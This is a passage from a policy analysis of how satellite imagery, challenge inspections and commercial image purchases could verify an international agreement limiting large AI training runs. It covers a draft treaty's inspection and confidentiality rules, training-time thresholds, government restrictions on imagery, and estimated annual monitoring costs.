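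Analysts at the Colorado meeting proposed a professional association, a system of accreditation and university courses. These would reduce mistakes but would not settle whether to publish a correct finding. For an AI agreement, it would make sense to give the operator or government a short time to respond before publication, much as the IAEA must let a state explain an inconsistency. An international team could keep its findings confidential during that time. Independent researchers could voluntarily do the same, but someone else might publish first.

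### What a draft agreement says about satellites

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. It combines national satellites with an international technical body. Each party would use its own technical means to check the others, and would promise not to interfere with theirs or deliberately hide anything from them. This wording comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

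Deliberate concealment is harder to define for data centres than for missiles, because any roof hides the chips and operators in hot countries have ordinary reasons to put substations indoors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists building underground and releasing heat into a large body of water as ways to evade satellites, but an operator might do either to save money. Negotiators could avoid arguments about motive by requiring operators to leave certain equipment visible, or to declare it if they put it indoors.

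The draft does not give the technical body its own intelligence service, arguing that this would be unprecedented and that states already have strong reasons to watch each other. But the IAEA has shown that an international body can buy and interpret commercial images without an intelligence service. Without its own imagery team, the body would have few ways to check what national intelligence services told it.

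The draft also has a problem with confidentiality. States are supposed to trust the technical body with sensitive information, and the draft cites the usual rule among intelligence services that whoever supplies information controls who else sees it. But the body would have to pass everything it received to both the United States and China. A third country with a source inside a hidden Chinese data centre would be foolish to report the site through this channel, because China could then look for the source. Commercial images are easier to share because they don't expose a source.

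### Challenge inspections

Under the same draft, a party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if it had credible information. The country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected and the requesting party would have to approve the inspectors, and no party would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

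The weakest part of the draft is its rule for approving inspections. An Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's stated model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of that convention's council vote to stop it.

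If a search program flagged 1,000 innocent buildings in one country, inspectors limited to 20 visits a year would need 50 years to visit them all. Image analysts would have to rule out most of the buildings using images, electricity records and the country's answers to questions, and save the inspections for the few that remained.

Even 24 hours may be too long to catch a violation in progress. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. It assumes that one H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a site with N of them would reach the limit in

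t = 10^24 / (N × 10^15) seconds.

For 100,000 H100-equivalents, this is less than three hours. For 10,000 it is about 28 hours, and for 1,000 nearly 12 days. Inspectors who arrived a day after the decision could find that the training run at the largest site had already finished. Satellite images would be most useful earlier, while the site was still under construction. The draft relies on monitoring the chips directly at declared sites.

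The draft rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for verifying clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, and somewhat useful at 1,000. This roughly agrees with the results of Clymer's program. The draft gives no rating for clusters of 100 or fewer, although it would regulate those with more than 16.

A state could also refuse to admit inspectors, even if it had agreed to let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that others could presume the state was hiding something more serious. The first rule is sensible, because otherwise a state could refuse without penalty. The presumption is riskier, since a state may have military secrets at the site that are unrelated to AI. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible, which would leave states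 fewer honest reasons to refuse.

If other measures failed, the draft would allow a state to sabotage or bomb a facility when it had credible evidence that superintelligence was being developed there. An analyst who mistook a factory for such a facility could then contribute to an attack on it. Under such an agreement, images alone should not count as credible evidence of what the chips inside a building are doing.

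### Companies and governments that withhold images

Any team that buys images depends on companies, and companies depend on governments for their licences. Puccioni and Ashdown list legal limits on how sharp commercial images may be, which areas companies may sell images of, and who may buy them. Governments have used several kinds of pressure:

- In October 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of Afghanistan during its military campaign there.
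- Until 2020, American rules prevented companies from selling images of Israel with a resolution finer than about 2 metres.
- In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images through an American government programme.
- In 2026 it asked companies to withhold recent images of Iran and nearby conflict areas.

Each of these could interfere with monitoring data centres. At a resolution of 2 metres, a large cooling fan covers a single pixel, so the old rule for Israel would have made it almost impossible to estimate a site's power. A delay of a few months could hide much of the work of converting an existing building into a data centre, as happened with Colossus. The danger is greatest when the government under investigation also licenses the supplier.

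Buying images from several countries is the obvious protection. By 2019, companies in eight countries, including China, France, South Korea and the United States, operated nearly 50 high-resolution imaging satellites, compared with five in 2010. A team could check American sites with Chinese or European images and Chinese sites with American ones. Using several suppliers would also make forgery harder. It would not help if allied governments imposed the same restriction, or if sanctions stopped the team from paying one of the suppliers.

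An agreement could also forbid governments from restricting image sales to the verifier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans interference with national technical means, but it is unclear whether this would cover sales restrictions, because a commercial satellite may not count as part of any party's own means of verification. Either way, the team should keep copies of the images it buys, because a government can stop a company from selling new images but would find it much harder to retrieve those the team already has.

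Regular purchases would also protect confidentiality, because a monthly order for images of every known site would not show the supplier which ones the team suspected.

### What monthly monitoring would cost

Suppose the team monitors 1,000 sites and buys one image of each every month, covering 25 square kilometres. At the lowest price given by the Federation of American Scientists, about $15 per square kilometre, the images would cost

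1,000 × 12 × 25 × $15 = $4.5 million a year.

The actual price could be much higher, since the Federation's range goes up to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The cost also depends on suppliers' minimum orders, which have commonly been 25 square kilometres for an archived image and 100 for a new one. The table shows the yearly cost at three prices.

| Price per square kilometre | 25 square kilometres per image | 100 square kilometres per image |
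|---|---|---|
| $15 | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| $50 | $15 million | $60 million |
| $300 | $90 million | $360 million |

The highest figures are probably unrealistic. The Federation says a recent, sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, 12,000 images would cost $36 million, but a customer buying that many could expect a discount. The lowest figure may be too optimistic, because it assumes the cheapest price and assumes that new images don't have a larger minimum order.

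The team could also save money by buying images of some sites less often. If 200 of the sites were under construction and needed monthly images, while the other 800 needed one every three months, the team would buy 5,600 images a year instead of 12,000. At the lowest price, with each image covering 25 square kilometres, those 5,600 images would cost $2.1 million.

Somebody also has to study the images. If each image took an hour, 12,000 would require about seven full-time analysts, or 14 if a second person checked every reading. Assuming $150,000 per analyst, including overheads, the team of 14 would cost $2.1 million a year. That excludes software, managers and any search for undeclared sites.

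The programme would acquire more than four times as many images as the IAEA did in 2025. Even so, its cost, $36 million for images and $2 million for analysts, would be about a quarter of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2022. Governments that wanted an AI agreement could afford this. They would probably find it harder to agree on who employs the analysts and who can send inspectors when the analysts have questions about an image.
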